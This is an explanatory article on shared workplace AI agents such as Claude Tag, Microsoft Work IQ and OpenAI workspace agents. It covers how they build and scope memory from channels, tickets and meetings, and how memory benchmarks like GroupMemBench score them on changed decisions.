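# Workplace AI agents inside firms: how they remember, coordinate work and can be overseen

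## What workplace agents are and how firms remembered things before them

A workplace agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that stays in a firm's chat channels and other tools, keeps a memory between tasks and can take actions there for many people. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A firm adds the agent to a channel roughly as it would add a new colleague, and anyone in the channel can then give it work. The big vendors released such agents in 2025 and 2026, and market them partly as a response to the old complaint that firms forget why they do things.

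A private chatbot serves one person in one window. That person supplies the background and carries the answer to wherever the work is. A workplace agent differs in four ways. A whole team shares it, so one employee's question and another's correction appear in the same conversation. It saves notes during one task and uses them in the next. It follows work as it happens by reading the channels where people discuss it, so nobody has to paste in a summary. It also acts in other tools, where it might file a bug report, edit a document or propose a change to the firm's code.

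Workplace agents differ from private assistants mainly in being shared, since many private assistants now also have a memory and can act. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sells two private assistants, Cowork and Claude Code, and also has a shared agent, Claude Tag. *How Claude Tag works*, documentation from Anthropic as it stood in July 2026, compares them by whose access the system uses and who sees the work. Cowork and Claude Code use one person's access and show the work to that person, while Claude Tag uses the team's access and shows the work to the team. Anthropic's documentation illustrates this with an invented chat thread. At 9:02 Jordan asks the agent what is still open before a product launch, and it starts reading 14 threads and a launch plan. At 9:06 Sam asks in the same thread for some vendor quotes as well, without addressing the agent by name. At 9:08 the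 agent reports back to everyone.

Once a team shares the agent, its memory of a remark one employee made in March can shape the answer another gets in October, even if the second employee never saw the remark.

### The systems used as examples

Microsoft's Work IQ is a layer that agents run on, not an agent itself. Microsoft's *From idea to deployment* (18 November 2025) says Work IQ gives the Copilot assistant and other agents a picture of how a person works and with whom. It divides Work IQ into data (emails, files, meetings and chats), memory (a person's style, habits and working relationships) and inference, which combines the two to suggest a next step. At launch the memory covered individuals, but by April 2026 Microsoft's preview documentation, *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)*, described it as also covering how teams work. In November 2026 Microsoft added Autopilot, a personal agent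 that runs on Work IQ and can watch channels in Teams, the company's chat program, and move a project along without a prompt, according to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026).

OpenAI launched its workspace agents on 22 April 2026 and has since made them generally available to business customers. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as agents that a team builds for a recurring job and uses together, in ChatGPT or in the chat program Slack. OpenAI's accountants, for example, built one that prepares parts of the month-end close. As of November 2026, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder chooses whether an agent in a Slack channel answers every message or only those that mention it.

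Slackbot is the assistant that Salesforce builds into Slack, which it owns. It sits next to Slack's shared channels, but in June 2026 it was still a private assistant for individual users, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (Nolan, 2026). By November 2026 Slack was promising that Slackbot would soon pass work from one agent to the next, with people involved at each step.

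Anthropic released Claude Tag for Slack in beta on 23 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), one Claude works with everyone in a channel and remembers relevant information from the channels it is in. If the firm turns on "ambient" behaviour, Claude also flags news without being asked and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. Claude Tag replaced an older Claude app for Slack. According to Anthropic's glossary, each employee linked a personal account to the older app, every request began a new session, and the app had no memory and did not start anything by itself.

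Open-source agents of this kind existed before OpenAI's April launch, though mostly as personal assistants. OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps, had already gone viral by then, according to TechYes' *Openai chatgpt workspace agents custom teams bots* (2026).

It is hard to say how widely workplace agents have spread, because the numbers come from the companies selling them. Slack counted more than 270,000 new agents on its platform in ten weeks of autumn 2026, but that count includes personal agents as well as shared ones. Anthropic's best-known figure, 65%, has been reported as a measure of two different things. Anthropic wrote that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code. Nolan, citing Cat Wu, who runs product for Claude Code and Cowork at Anthropic, reported that it approves and merges 65% of the code changes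 that team submits. Neither source explains how the figure was calculated.

### An example firm

As an example, an imaginary firm of 200 people sells appointment software to clinics, which pay by card each month. Its staff talk in channels, which are chat rooms that each have a name and a subject. Any employee can open #billing and #support, but #legal is private and only its members can read it. Staff record each task in a ticket, a numbered record with a description, an owner and a status. The programmers keep the firm's code in a repository, which also preserves every past change with its author, its date and a short message.

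An agent reaches a firm's tools, such as its ticket tracker, through connectors, which are links that let the agent read or act in those tools. Each connector needs a login, either an employee's own or a service account that belongs to a program. If the agent closes a ticket through a service account, the tracker shows the agent's name, no matter who asked for the work. Anthropic calls this arrangement agent identity.

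### Where firms kept what they knew

Management researchers were asking where firms keep what they have learned long before AI agents were available. Much of the later work starts from a 1991 article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, *Organizational Memory*, which defined organisational memory as stored information from a firm's past that people can use in present decisions. Walsh and Ungson did not limit this memory to written records. They listed five places inside the firm that hold it, which they called storage bins, and one outside.

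| Place | What it holds | In the example firm |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Individuals | What employees remember, and their own notes | The support lead recalls which clinics pay late, and why |
| Culture | Shared stories and habits of thought | "We never lock a clinic out on a Monday" |
| Transformations | Procedures that turn inputs into outputs | The steps for closing the month's accounts |
| Structures | Roles and the relations between them | Refunds over a set sum need the finance head |
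| Ecology | The physical layout of the workplace | Support and billing share a room and overhear each other |
| External archives | What outsiders hold about the firm | Former employees, regulators, the press |

Chat archives don't fit neatly into this list, which is one reason workplace agents are interesting. They keep conversations between individuals that used to be lost, in a form that a program can search. Most of the other places keep the result of a decision but not the argument for it. For example, a refund rule still works after everyone has forgotten the dispute that led to it.

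The example firm's software used to suspend a clinic's account 14 days after a failed card payment. One spring a programmer changed the 14 to 30. The ticket read "Raise grace period to 30 days" and closed the same afternoon, and the message in the repository repeated the ticket's number. The reason for the change was that publicly funded clinics need an official to approve a new card, which can take four weeks, and one of them had lost access to its appointment list in the middle of a working day. The support lead, the programmer and the firm's lawyer agreed on the change in a short call. Afterwards the lawyer mentioned in #legal that the firm had promised that clinic in writing that it would not happen again.

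Two years later, a new analyst notices how much money goes unpaid during the extra 16 days and asks in #billing why the number is 30. The programmer has left. The records show what changed, when, and who changed it, but not why, and nothing in them indicates that going back to 14 would break a promise. Michael Nygard, a software architect, wrote in a 2011 essay on documenting design decisions that a newcomer who can't find the reasons for a decision can only accept it blindly or change it blindly.

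The programmer reasonably left the reason out of the ticket, which was written for people who had been on the call and didn't need it. Jonathan Grudin, a researcher on software for groups, pointed out in 1988 that such systems tend to fail when one person does the extra work and somebody else gets the benefit. Writing down reasons for a stranger who will read them two years later is a clear example. Nygard's remedy was a short file beside the code for each important decision, with its context and consequences. This works when people write the file, but they may not write one for a change from 14 to 30, because it doesn't look important at the time.

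This is the gap that vendors propose to fill. An agent that can't see a team's daily conversations misses the "why" behind its decisions, Slack argues, and an agent that can see them needs no one to do the writing up. The argument has force. Had an agent been reading #support that spring, it would have had the clinic's complaint and perhaps a remark about slow card approvals, and it could have offered both to the analyst. It would not have had the call, which left no text. Nor would it have had the promise, at least in #billing. Under the rules in Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, what the agent learns in a private channel stays in that channel's own store. So the analyst would get half the reason, quite possibly in the tone of a complete one. (A human colleague who moved from the legal team to billing would bring the other half along, which is where the vendors' favourite word, "teammate",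 starts to mislead.)

### What people can't write down, and who knows what

Even a firm that recorded every call would miss some knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. A person can recognise a face without being able to list the features they recognised it by. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. He found no one who had built a working one from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

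Anthropic claims that following a team's channels and data gives Claude the "tacit knowledge" it needs to do its best work. This can't be quite right in Polanyi's sense, since an agent that learns from messages learns from what people managed to put into words. Collins's 2010 work suggests a more charitable reading, because it distinguishes knowledge that people cannot state from knowledge that they could state but don't, either because nobody asks or because everyone present already has it. The reason for the 30 days is knowledge of the second kind, which is common in channels. The support lead's feel for which angry clinic is about to cancel may not be in any channel, but its results are, because she answers some messages within minutes and lets others wait. An agent might pick up that pattern without the judgement behind it.

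A colleague could probably have answered the analyst's question in #billing too, by saying "ask the support lead, she was there". In the mid-1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner named this kind of knowledge transactive memory. He started with couples, who divide up what they remember. One partner keeps track of birthdays, the other knows where the insurance papers are, and each needs to know only that the other knows. A group that does this can draw on far more knowledge than any one member has. It depends on members keeping up to date on who knows what, passing new information to the person who handles that subject, and going to that person with questions.

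Experiments support the idea, within limits. Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote reported in 1995 that groups whose members learned to assemble a radio together later remembered the procedure better, and made fewer mistakes, than groups whose members had trained separately. In a 1991 experiment by Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond, dating couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when they could divide the material as they liked, but less when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember. The imposed scheme seems to have interfered with the one the couples already had. A laboratory memory test is very different from a billing team's work, but the result is a reason to ask what happens when staff have their own sense of who knows what and the firm introduces a new system for it.

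Some firms are already doing so. The web company Vercel has an agent called V that answers most employees' questions and brings in specialist agents when it needs them. About two-thirds of the company uses it every week, according to Slack, whose platform V runs on. V now answers some of the questions employees used to take to the support lead, so she may no longer hear them.

An agent in the example firm's #billing channel raises the questions of what it knows, who can check it and who depends on it. Its knowledge depends on which channels, tickets and meetings fed its notes, and on which reasons never reached it. The analyst may be unable to open the thread behind an answer, while the support lead, who could correct the answer, may never see it. On dependence, Walsh and Ungson observed in 1991 that organisational memory has a political side, because people who control information that others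 need gain influence over them. With an agent, some of that influence can pass to the vendor. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic drops Claude Tag into Slack, replacing its Claude app* argues that whichever system becomes the default presence in a firm's chat gains a data advantage, since it absorbs context that is hard to replicate later. If the support lead retires and the firm then changes vendors without keeping the agent's notes, the next analyst will find the number 30 in the repository and have nobody to ask about it.

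## How an agent builds a memory from channels, tickets, code and meetings

An agent in the example firm could help the analyst only with facts in its records. To record a fact, the agent has to read it, judge it worth keeping, put it into words and save it where it will look again. Someone then has to correct the entry when the fact changes.

A refund limit that changes over time illustrates these steps. In February the firm's finance head posts in #billing that support staff may refund up to $500 without asking her. In September a large clinic complains about a double charge, and deep in the thread about it she writes "make it 1,000 from now on, a month costs the big clinics more than that". Nobody edits the ticket template for refund requests, which still reads "Over $500: needs finance approval". In November a support employee asks the agent whether an $800 refund needs approval. The agent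 should answer no, because the September message raised the limit to $1,000.

### What the agent reads

Claude Tag works in sessions, each usually tied to one thread. According to Anthropic, as of October 2026, Claude reads the session's thread and the channel's history, including pinned items. It can also search the workspace by keyword, including public channels it hasn't joined, as any Slack user can. Administrators can narrow that search, and it doesn't work in channels that include guests.

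Claude doesn't see everything in a channel. If someone mentions it halfway down an existing thread, it gets only a window of the thread's messages, and the system filters out replies from other bots. The finance head's sentence could easily fall outside that window. Claude also stops reading a channel's top-level messages once about 100 have arrived since it last posted there, and starts again when someone mentions it. Anthropic sensibly advises people to restate anything critical in a long thread, but the people in the refund thread had no reason to think they were writing for the agent.

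When someone edits a Slack message, Claude receives both the old and the new wording, but it gets no notice when someone deletes a reply and keeps the version it read. If the finance head had typed 10,000 by mistake, she would need to correct it in a new reply, since deleting the message would leave the wrong figure in the session's transcript.

Claude reads code and tickets at their source. For each task, it copies the repository into a temporary cloud computer that disappears a few minutes after the session finishes its turn. It reads tickets through a connector to the ticket tracker, so it sees the current ticket template. Afterwards it has the session's transcript and any notes it took.

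Microsoft's Work IQ draws on emails, files, chats, calendars, meeting transcripts and signals of how often people work together, according to Microsoft. Firms can also use Copilot connectors to bring in data from other vendors' systems, such as a ticket tracker. Work IQ copies much of what it takes in, so an agent using it may search a copy of the tracker's data without ever opening the tracker.

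### What it writes down

As of 4 December 2026, Anthropic lists three ways Claude Tag builds its memory. An employee can tell Claude to remember something, for example that reports go out as tables. Claude can save facts on its own while it works, such as a decision the channel made. It can also read transcripts of earlier sessions in the channel, but it can't search the full text of all of them, so the person asking has to name a period or a topic.

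The second way matters most for the refund limit, because people rarely stop to dictate a note. Claude decides what to save, and Anthropic warns that it may not keep something said in passing. The February announcement was a separate post and looks like a decision, but the September change was half a sentence in a thread about something else. Claude could plausibly save the announcement and miss the later change.

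Anthropic also tells users to keep saved instructions short, because long entries crowd out other text. A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, and the notes share that space with the thread and any documents the task needs. Anthropic recommends using memory for stable facts and keeping longer playbooks in a repository. If an employee attaches a document and says what to remember from it, Claude saves those details but not the file. Short entries are easy to read and check, but they leave out reasons. "Refund limit: $500" follows the advice but doesn't record who set the limit, when or why.

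Microsoft's Copilot memory describes a person more than a team. Patton (2026), in *A closer look at Work IQ*, divides it into explicit memory, which a user creates on purpose, and implicit memory, which Copilot infers from the user's past chats. In Patton's example, someone tells Copilot that they don't like answers in the passive, and Copilot stores a preference for the active voice. Copilot may update or discard older inferred details as it learns which are useful, according to Microsoft's undated preview documentation. A refund limit would get into this kind of memory only if an employee happened to discuss it with Copilot.

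### Where the notes are kept, and who can change them

In the December version of Claude Tag's rules, each channel has its own notes, which Claude reads while it works in that channel. Claude can also save workspace notes from any public channel, but not from a private one such as #legal. It reads workspace notes in every channel, including private ones. One-to-one direct messages have separate notes.

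The support employee in November may well ask in #support. If Claude saved the February limit as a channel note in #billing, it won't read that note in #support and will have to search or guess. If it saved the limit as a workspace note, it will read the note in #support, whether or not the limit is correct. The result depends on how Claude filed one post nine months earlier, which the employee has no obvious reason to think about.

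Anyone in a channel can ask Claude to list that channel's notes and to change or forget an entry. An Owner, the highest role in a firm's Claude account, can also view, edit and delete the files that hold the notes. Members' changes need no approval, so a trainee in #billing could raise the refund limit recorded in Claude's memory just by asking. Members can therefore fix mistakes quickly, but they can also easily introduce errors, by accident or on purpose.

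In July 2026, according to Anthropic, what Claude learned in public channels was shared automatically across the workspace, so a decision recorded in one channel was available in others. Under the December rules, channel notes stay in their channel and only workspace notes are shared.

Neither version fully matches the June 2026 launch announcement, in which Anthropic told administrators that everything, including Claude's memories, would stay within the channels they defined, and that a Claude set up for sales would not pass memories to one set up for engineering. Under the July rules, that was true only if the sales channel was private or in a different workspace. The December rules come closer, but Claude can still save a workspace note in a public sales channel and read it in an engineering channel. An administrator who wants to keep two teams' memories separate should make their channels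 private.

A channel can also switch between public and private. If the firm made #billing private, its channel notes would stay with it, but any workspace notes that Claude had already saved there would remain readable everywhere until an Owner deleted them. Anthropic has reversed its rule for private channels that become public. In July, new sessions in such a channel did not read its old notes. By December, the notes stayed with the channel and Claude kept using them. If the example firm opened #legal to everyone, an employee who joined could ask Claude for its notes and might find the written promise to the clinic among them.

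Correcting a note doesn't erase the transcript behind it. As of December 2026, according to Anthropic, notes last until someone deletes them, and the setting that clears inactive sessions doesn't affect them. Transcripts are separate, and no control deletes the transcript of a single thread. If someone tells Claude to forget the $500 limit, Claude could still find it when asked to look back at February's sessions.

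OpenAI divides memory differently, according to where people run the agent. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, an agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and doesn't cross-reference the two. If the finance head corrects the agent in #billing, the correction doesn't reach an analyst who asks the same agent in ChatGPT. The split protects private conversations, but the agent can give the same person different answers in Slack and ChatGPT. OpenAI logs each time an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory. OpenAI's help page, as of November, had a heading for files and memory but explained only files, so it is unclear how an ordinary employee would check or fix a memory entry.

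Copilot stores its memory in a hidden folder in each user's mailbox. Employees can delete a saved memory directly. To remove a detail Copilot has inferred, they can delete every chat in which it came up, and Copilot drops it within seven days. Otherwise, according to Microsoft, they have to turn off the whole setting or go to an IT administrator, and the inferred memories come back if they turn the setting on again within 30 days. Administrators can search and delete these memories but can't restrict what kind of information Copilot adds to them.

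### Meetings, and what a summary leaves out

The call that settled the 30-day grace period left no text, but firms can now fix that by recording calls. Microsoft makes sure its own meetings are AI-enabled, and often recorded, so that Work IQ can draw on them. It advises its customers to do roughly the same.

Meeting transcripts are long, so these systems usually store summaries of them. According to itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), a repost of a Microsoft notice to administrators, Copilot uses AI to summarize a person's emails, chats and meeting transcripts and keeps the summaries in that person's mailbox. Microsoft acknowledges that the summaries may be inaccurate, and each one links to its sources. A summary lasts as long as its source, and a user can delete it only by deleting the source. Initially, Copilot uses the summaries mainly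 to answer questions about people.

Tying the summary to its source is a good design choice. A reader who doubts the summary can open the transcript, and the summary is never kept after its source is deleted. The drawback is that if the firm deletes recordings after a year, it loses the summaries too. Claude Tag's notes, by contrast, can remain for years after all their sources are gone, when nobody can check them.

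Summaries also tend to keep the outcome of a discussion and leave out the reasoning. A fair summary of the grace-period call would be "agreed to extend the grace period from 14 to 30 days", but the analyst could already get that from the ticket. The useful part was the reason for the change, which the summarising model might leave out if it didn't treat it as the main point of the call. The summary could also omit that someone had objected, or had agreed only until the next price change.

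In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Slack's product chief, Jaime DeLanghe, recalls research from Slack's early days showing that conversation did not turn into knowledge by itself and that people still had to repeat themselves. The article advises asking agents why a team decided something and how the context has shifted since, as well as what it decided. That works if the firm keeps the thread or the transcript. An agent that has only the summary can still produce a plausible reason for the 30 days, and the analyst would have no way to tell it from the real one.

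### Search, notes or an index

The products combine three designs, and each has drawbacks in freshness, repeatability (whether the same question gets the same answer) and ease of inspection.

The simplest design stores nothing new and searches the firm's records when it gets a question. Its answers draw on the latest version of each record, but that version can still state the wrong rule, as the ticket template does. Results also vary with the wording of the question. A keyword search for "refund limit" finds the February post but misses "make it 1,000 from now on", which contains neither word. An employee can open only the messages the search found and can't see which ones it missed.

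Short curated notes make answers more repeatable. Everyone who asks in #billing gets an answer that starts from the same entries, and a person can read the whole list in a few minutes. Anthropic also gives Owners a page that shows what memory Claude has saved. But notes can go out of date, because they change only when a person or the agent edits them, and nothing in the text of a wrong note shows that it is wrong.

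The third design builds an index or profile from everything people do. Work IQ is an example, though Microsoft keeps changing its layers. In November 2025 they were data, memory and inference. By March 2026 they were data, context, and skills and tools, with memory as one part of context. Microsoft's *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs*, published before the APIs' June release, lists chat, context, tools and workspaces. Work IQ still makes inferences, though no layer is now called inference. *Nadella Puts AI at the Center of Workplace Collaboration* (Davis, 2026) reports that in November Microsoft made Work IQ the base of a larger platform called Microsoft IQ.

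Work IQ maps a firm's content into a semantic index, which finds text by meaning as well as by matching words, and adds inferences about people's roles, projects and contacts. It processes new messages and files continuously, so it should pick up the September thread without anyone's help. Data from a connector is only as recent as the last copy, but Microsoft has an early preview of "federated" connectors that skip the index and read the source in real time.

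The main weakness of Work IQ is that its answers are hard to reproduce. Dodd Willingham, a product manager in Microsoft's IT department, says Copilot's scores for quality and user satisfaction kept rising during a period when the company wasn't adding content to it, which Willingham credits to Work IQ. The answer to a question can therefore change over a few months even if nobody edits a document, and a billing team would struggle to find out why. Answers also differ between people, because Work IQ uses only what the person asking is allowed to see. They are harder to inspect too, because models inside Work IQ select and package the relevant material before an agent receives it. Microsoft's chat interface cites its sources, which helps people check a single answer, but nobody can read through the index the way a team can read through its notes.

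### A memory that people approve

None of these designs makes anyone responsible for deciding which refund limit is right. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that does. The design comes from SAP Signavio, the business-process unit of the software company SAP, and is meant for large firms where thousands of agents might each have their own prompt and their own version of the rules. In the paper's running example, a company accepts invoices that differ from the order by up to €250, later lowers the threshold to €100, and needs every agent to follow the new figure after one change.

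Their unit of memory is the process atom, an entry that holds exactly one rule. Each atom has a name, a reference to its source, and a three-part text that states when the rule applies, what to do, and why the rule exists. Tags tie it to a department, a process or a type of document. The refund limit would become an atom that applies to support staff handling refunds. Its action would be "up to $1,000, no finance approval", and its purpose would be the finance head's reason, which a one-line channel note has no place for.

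Software first extracts candidate atoms for the memory from policies, manuals and other sources. A component called the Global Curator checks that each candidate has a clear scope and a single rule, and compares it with stored atoms to find duplicates and conflicts. It then proposes additions, changes and removals, which a human expert accepts, edits or rejects. When an agent later needs the rules for a task, a retriever filters the atoms by tag, picks the relevant ones by meaning and passes on only those required.

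Kirchdorfer and colleagues give two reasons for keeping people in charge. First, one entry guides many agents across departments, so a mistake in it spreads. Second, resolving conflicts between sources often depends on who has authority. If a manual and a local policy give different thresholds, procurement might decide which one applies to invoices, and finance which one applies to payments. Kirchdorfer and colleagues add that not everyone who can read a rule should be able to change it. By contrast, anyone in a channel can both read and change Claude Tag's notes for that channel.

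Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested the idea on a small invented company. An agent received employees' purchase requests and had to either create an order in the right form or refuse the request. The company's 11 purchasing rules were spread over five documents, with four irrelevant ones mixed in. The researchers wrote ten requests and ran each one four times with two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared three set-ups and measured how often the agent followed the rules.

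| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| No company rules | 30% | 30% |
| Search over the documents | 70% | 80% |
| Process atoms | 88% | 95% |

The search set-up cut the documents into overlapping pieces of about 600 characters and turned each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It scored each piece by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the request's vector and the piece's vector divided by the product of their lengths, and gave the agent the five highest-scoring pieces. This kind of search can miss rules that apply to every request, because their text isn't especially similar to any particular one. In one case, an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the budget that pays for them. The company requires one for every purchase, but that rule was in a finance policy that wasn't about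 notebooks, so the search didn't return it and the agent placed the order.

The atoms mostly failed in the other direction, with the agent refusing allowed requests in some runs. Kirchdorfer and colleagues traced this to an atom that the extraction software had made too broad. In the example firm, an agent might demand finance approval for every refund because one entry left out the words "over $1,000".

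The experiment is weaker evidence for human curation than it may seem, mainly because software extracted the atoms automatically and the experiment didn't measure what human review adds. The best evidence for review is the badly drawn atom, which a purchasing expert might have caught. Each score rests on 40 runs of ten requests, so the atoms beat search by about seven runs for one model and six for the other. The same people wrote the documents, the rules and the correct answers. They didn't test an agent that reads all the documents, calling this unrealistic and unscalable for a large enterprise, but nine documents would probably have fitted in the model's context, and a firm of 200 people might well start that way. The experiment also didn't change a rule halfway through, which is the case the refund limit raises.

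A firm can also take a rule like this out of the agent's memory. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a firm's process diagrams into running software, in which agents handle the steps that need judgement and fixed conditions decide where a case goes next. The refund limit would then be a number in a condition that the software checks on every refund, whatever is in the agent's notes, though somebody would still have had to change that number in September.

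### What happens in November

The support employee has now asked about the $800. The answers below are based on the rules published by the vendors and by Kirchdorfer and colleagues, with some guesses about what a model would notice.

| Design | What the agent has to go on | Likely answer |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Search when asked | The February post and the template, and the September reply if the search finds it | Needs approval, unless it finds the reply and goes by the dates |
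| Claude Tag channel note, asked in #billing | "$500", unless Claude or a colleague updated the note | Needs approval |
| Claude Tag channel note, asked in #support | No note, so whatever a search finds | As for search |
| Claude Tag workspace note from February | "$500", in every channel | Needs approval, wherever anyone asks |
| OpenAI agent in Slack | The memory for the channel where the employee asks | Right only if someone corrected it in that channel |
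| Work IQ | Whatever the employee may see, chosen by meaning | Could go either way, and could differ for the finance head |
| Process atoms | "$1,000" once the finance head has approved the change | No approval needed |

The last row depends on a remark in a chat thread reaching the curator, which wouldn't happen yet because Kirchdorfer and colleagues built extraction only for PDF documents. If the remark did get there, the curator should notice the conflict with $500 and refer it to the finance head. The agents would keep using $500 until she dealt with it.

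Most of the wrong answers here are cautious. The employee asks for approval that nobody requires, the finance head says "I thought we'd raised that", and they lose ten minutes. If the firm had instead lowered the limit from $1,000 to $500, equally stale entries would have let through refunds that the finance head meant to stop.

Regular upkeep would have helped. Anthropic advises asking Claude to list its notes, correcting any errors, and telling Claude to record the corrections so the mistakes don't come back. In July Anthropic suggested reviewing the list when a channel's work shifted. By December it also suggested a routine that repeats the review on a schedule, and said weekly works well. The addition is reasonable because teams seldom notice exactly when their work shifts.

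Weekly reviews work better than rare ones. In the week after the September thread, the agent would have a short list of notes to compare with seven days of messages, and "make it 1,000" would be one of a handful of possible changes. By November, it would be one sentence among thousands. The instruction "Drop entries that no longer apply" gives the agent little to work with, because "Refund limit: $500" looks valid on its own. It would be better for the agent to check each entry against the week's threads and the current ticket template, and post any mismatch in #billing for the finance head to settle. Deleting the old entry wouldn't be enough, because the next session would find no note, search, and come back with $500 from the template.

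So the firm has to change both the note and the template. The note should read something like "Since September, support may refund up to $1,000 without finance approval. This replaces the $500 limit, because a month costs large clinics more than $500. Direct questions to the finance head." If nobody edits the template, the agent will read the $500 limit again the next time it opens a refund ticket, and may save it.

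## How well agents recall what many people said

A firm's channels hold thousands of statements by dozens of people. In 2026, several research groups tested how well agents answer questions from such records. Most systems did poorly, particularly on decisions that had changed.

### Why a group's record is harder to use

Developers built most memory systems for conversations between one person and one assistant. Unlike in a shared channel, "I" in these conversations always means the same person, a newer statement can usually replace an older one, and the assistant has no other users to keep information from.

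To keep track of who said what, an agent needs more than the sender's name on each message. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the person who supplies a piece of information from the person it concerns. For example, a support lead might write that she thinks the lawyer has agreed to a contract change. If the agent stores this as "the lawyer has agreed", it records her guess as the lawyer's commitment.

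Some speakers also have more authority than others. A trainee who writes "I thought anything over $300 needed approval" hasn't changed the refund rule, but the finance head can change it with a brief message. Timing also matters. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* that a proposal and the decision that overrides it can look very similar, while the message that settles the matter may share few words with a later question about it.

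When two people disagree, both of their statements may be current. If the support lead wants a clinic's account kept open and the finance head wants it closed, a memory that keeps only the latest statement loses one of their positions. The right answer also depends on who is asking, since an agent that has read payroll data for the finance head mustn't reveal it to a programmer. Permissions can prevent some of these leaks, but an agent that already holds the data also has to judge what to tell each person.

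### GroupMemBench

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests these difficulties. The team, from Microsoft and the University of California, Santa Barbara, had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 120,000 workplace messages, split equally between technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. A map of projects, people and deadlines determined who wrote each message and whom it answered. By design, about 5% of messages contain a mistake, an outdated reference or a digression, a quarter of replies challenge an earlier point, and the groups reverse 352 decisions.

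The benchmark has 745 questions, each from a named member of a group. They fall into six types:

- **Multi-hop** questions (182) require the agent to connect distant messages. In the example firm, one message might say "Priya signed off on Tuesday's fix" and another, weeks earlier, might explain what the fix was.
- **Update** questions (107) concern a decision that changed, like the refund limit. They can ask for the current value, the old one or the reason for the change.
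- **Term ambiguity** questions (106) use the asker's vocabulary when the evidence uses someone else's. Support might say "lockout" where billing writes "suspension".
- **User-implicit** questions (49) depend on who "I" is, as in "Who do I still need a reply from?"
- **Temporal** questions (162) depend on dates. To interpret "by Friday", the agent has to check when someone wrote it.
- **Abstention** questions (139) ask about something nobody discussed, and the agent should say that it doesn't know.

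The team compared purpose-built memory systems with BM25, a plain keyword search. BM25 ranks messages by how often they contain the question's words, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for message length. It passes the original messages to the model that writes the answer. Memory systems such as Mem0 and Hindsight process messages as they arrive and store extracted facts or rewritten notes. HippoRAG searches a graph that links the people and things in the messages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a slightly smaller, filtered set of the questions.

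| Question type | Keyword search | Mem0 | HippoRAG | Hindsight |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Multi-hop | 40 | 22 | 40 | 42 |
| Update | 25 | 5 | 27 | 18 |
| Term ambiguity | 14 | 11 | 30 | 38 |
| User-implicit | 41 | 20 | 43 | 41 |
| Temporal | 55 | 17 | 30 | 55 |
| Abstention | 78 | 83 | 75 | 77 |
| All questions | 43 | 26 | 40 | 46 |

Keyword search beat four of the five agent memory systems overall. The fifth, Hindsight, beat it by three points, but building its memory cost about $32 per business domain, while the keyword index cost almost nothing. No method scored above 28% on updated decisions. Mem0 tended to store the new decision beside the old one without marking which applied, and Hindsight's merged notes tended to keep the old decision.

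One question shows how information gets lost. A compliance officer asks whose agreement she needs on formatting rules. Her own earlier post named Finance and Data Engineering, and keyword search found it. Mem0 had reduced other people's messages to "Phase is Risk: Formatting Inconsistencies", and the agent guessed Legal, Risk and Reporting. A-Mem returned three posts on the subject by a more talkative colleague, and the agent gave no answer. HippoRAG combined the lists from several people's requests, so its answer was too long. Hindsight had heavily rewritten the post but kept the officer's name attached to the request, and it answered correctly.

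Yang and colleagues found that the systems failed mostly because they didn't retrieve the right message. This happened on 41–79% of questions, depending on the system and domain. On another 7–24%, the model had the message but still answered wrongly. The exception was questions involving ambiguous terms, where the model usually failed to connect one person's word with another's even when it had the right message.

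The absolute scores are low partly by design, because the benchmark includes only questions that a search-based agent had failed. That filter should have hurt keyword search more than the memory systems, which makes keyword search's good results more surprising. A more serious objection is that the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their memories, and a better model might have written better ones. GPT-5 wrote the final answers.

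### Scores with newer models

The older memory systems still scored well below keyword search when Zheng and colleagues reran the benchmark with two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-luna. In each run, the same model built the memory and answered the questions. Keyword search scored 45% with DeepSeek and 46% with GPT. Mem0 scored about 21% with both models, and A-Mem and HippoRAG about 27%. The researchers' own design, which keeps every message word for word beside its structured notes, scored higher than keyword search with DeepSeek (48%) but lower with GPT (43%).

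Better designs have helped more. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Propose, Verify, Commit*, got 68% using Alibaba's qwen3.7-max, against 46% for keyword search with the same model. In their system, the model proposes changes to the memory when a message arrives. Ordinary code then checks that the new value appears in the message and that the entry to be replaced exists. The old entry stays, with a link to its replacement. For each question, the model can search up to ten times, using what it has found to choose its next search.

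The team then removed parts of the system one at a time. Limiting the model to one round of searching lowered the score by 8 points to 60%, hiding the links between old and new decisions lowered it by 5, and dropping the check on new entries lowered it by 2. The system did worse than Mem0 on questions where the right response was to abstain, scoring 79% against 93%.

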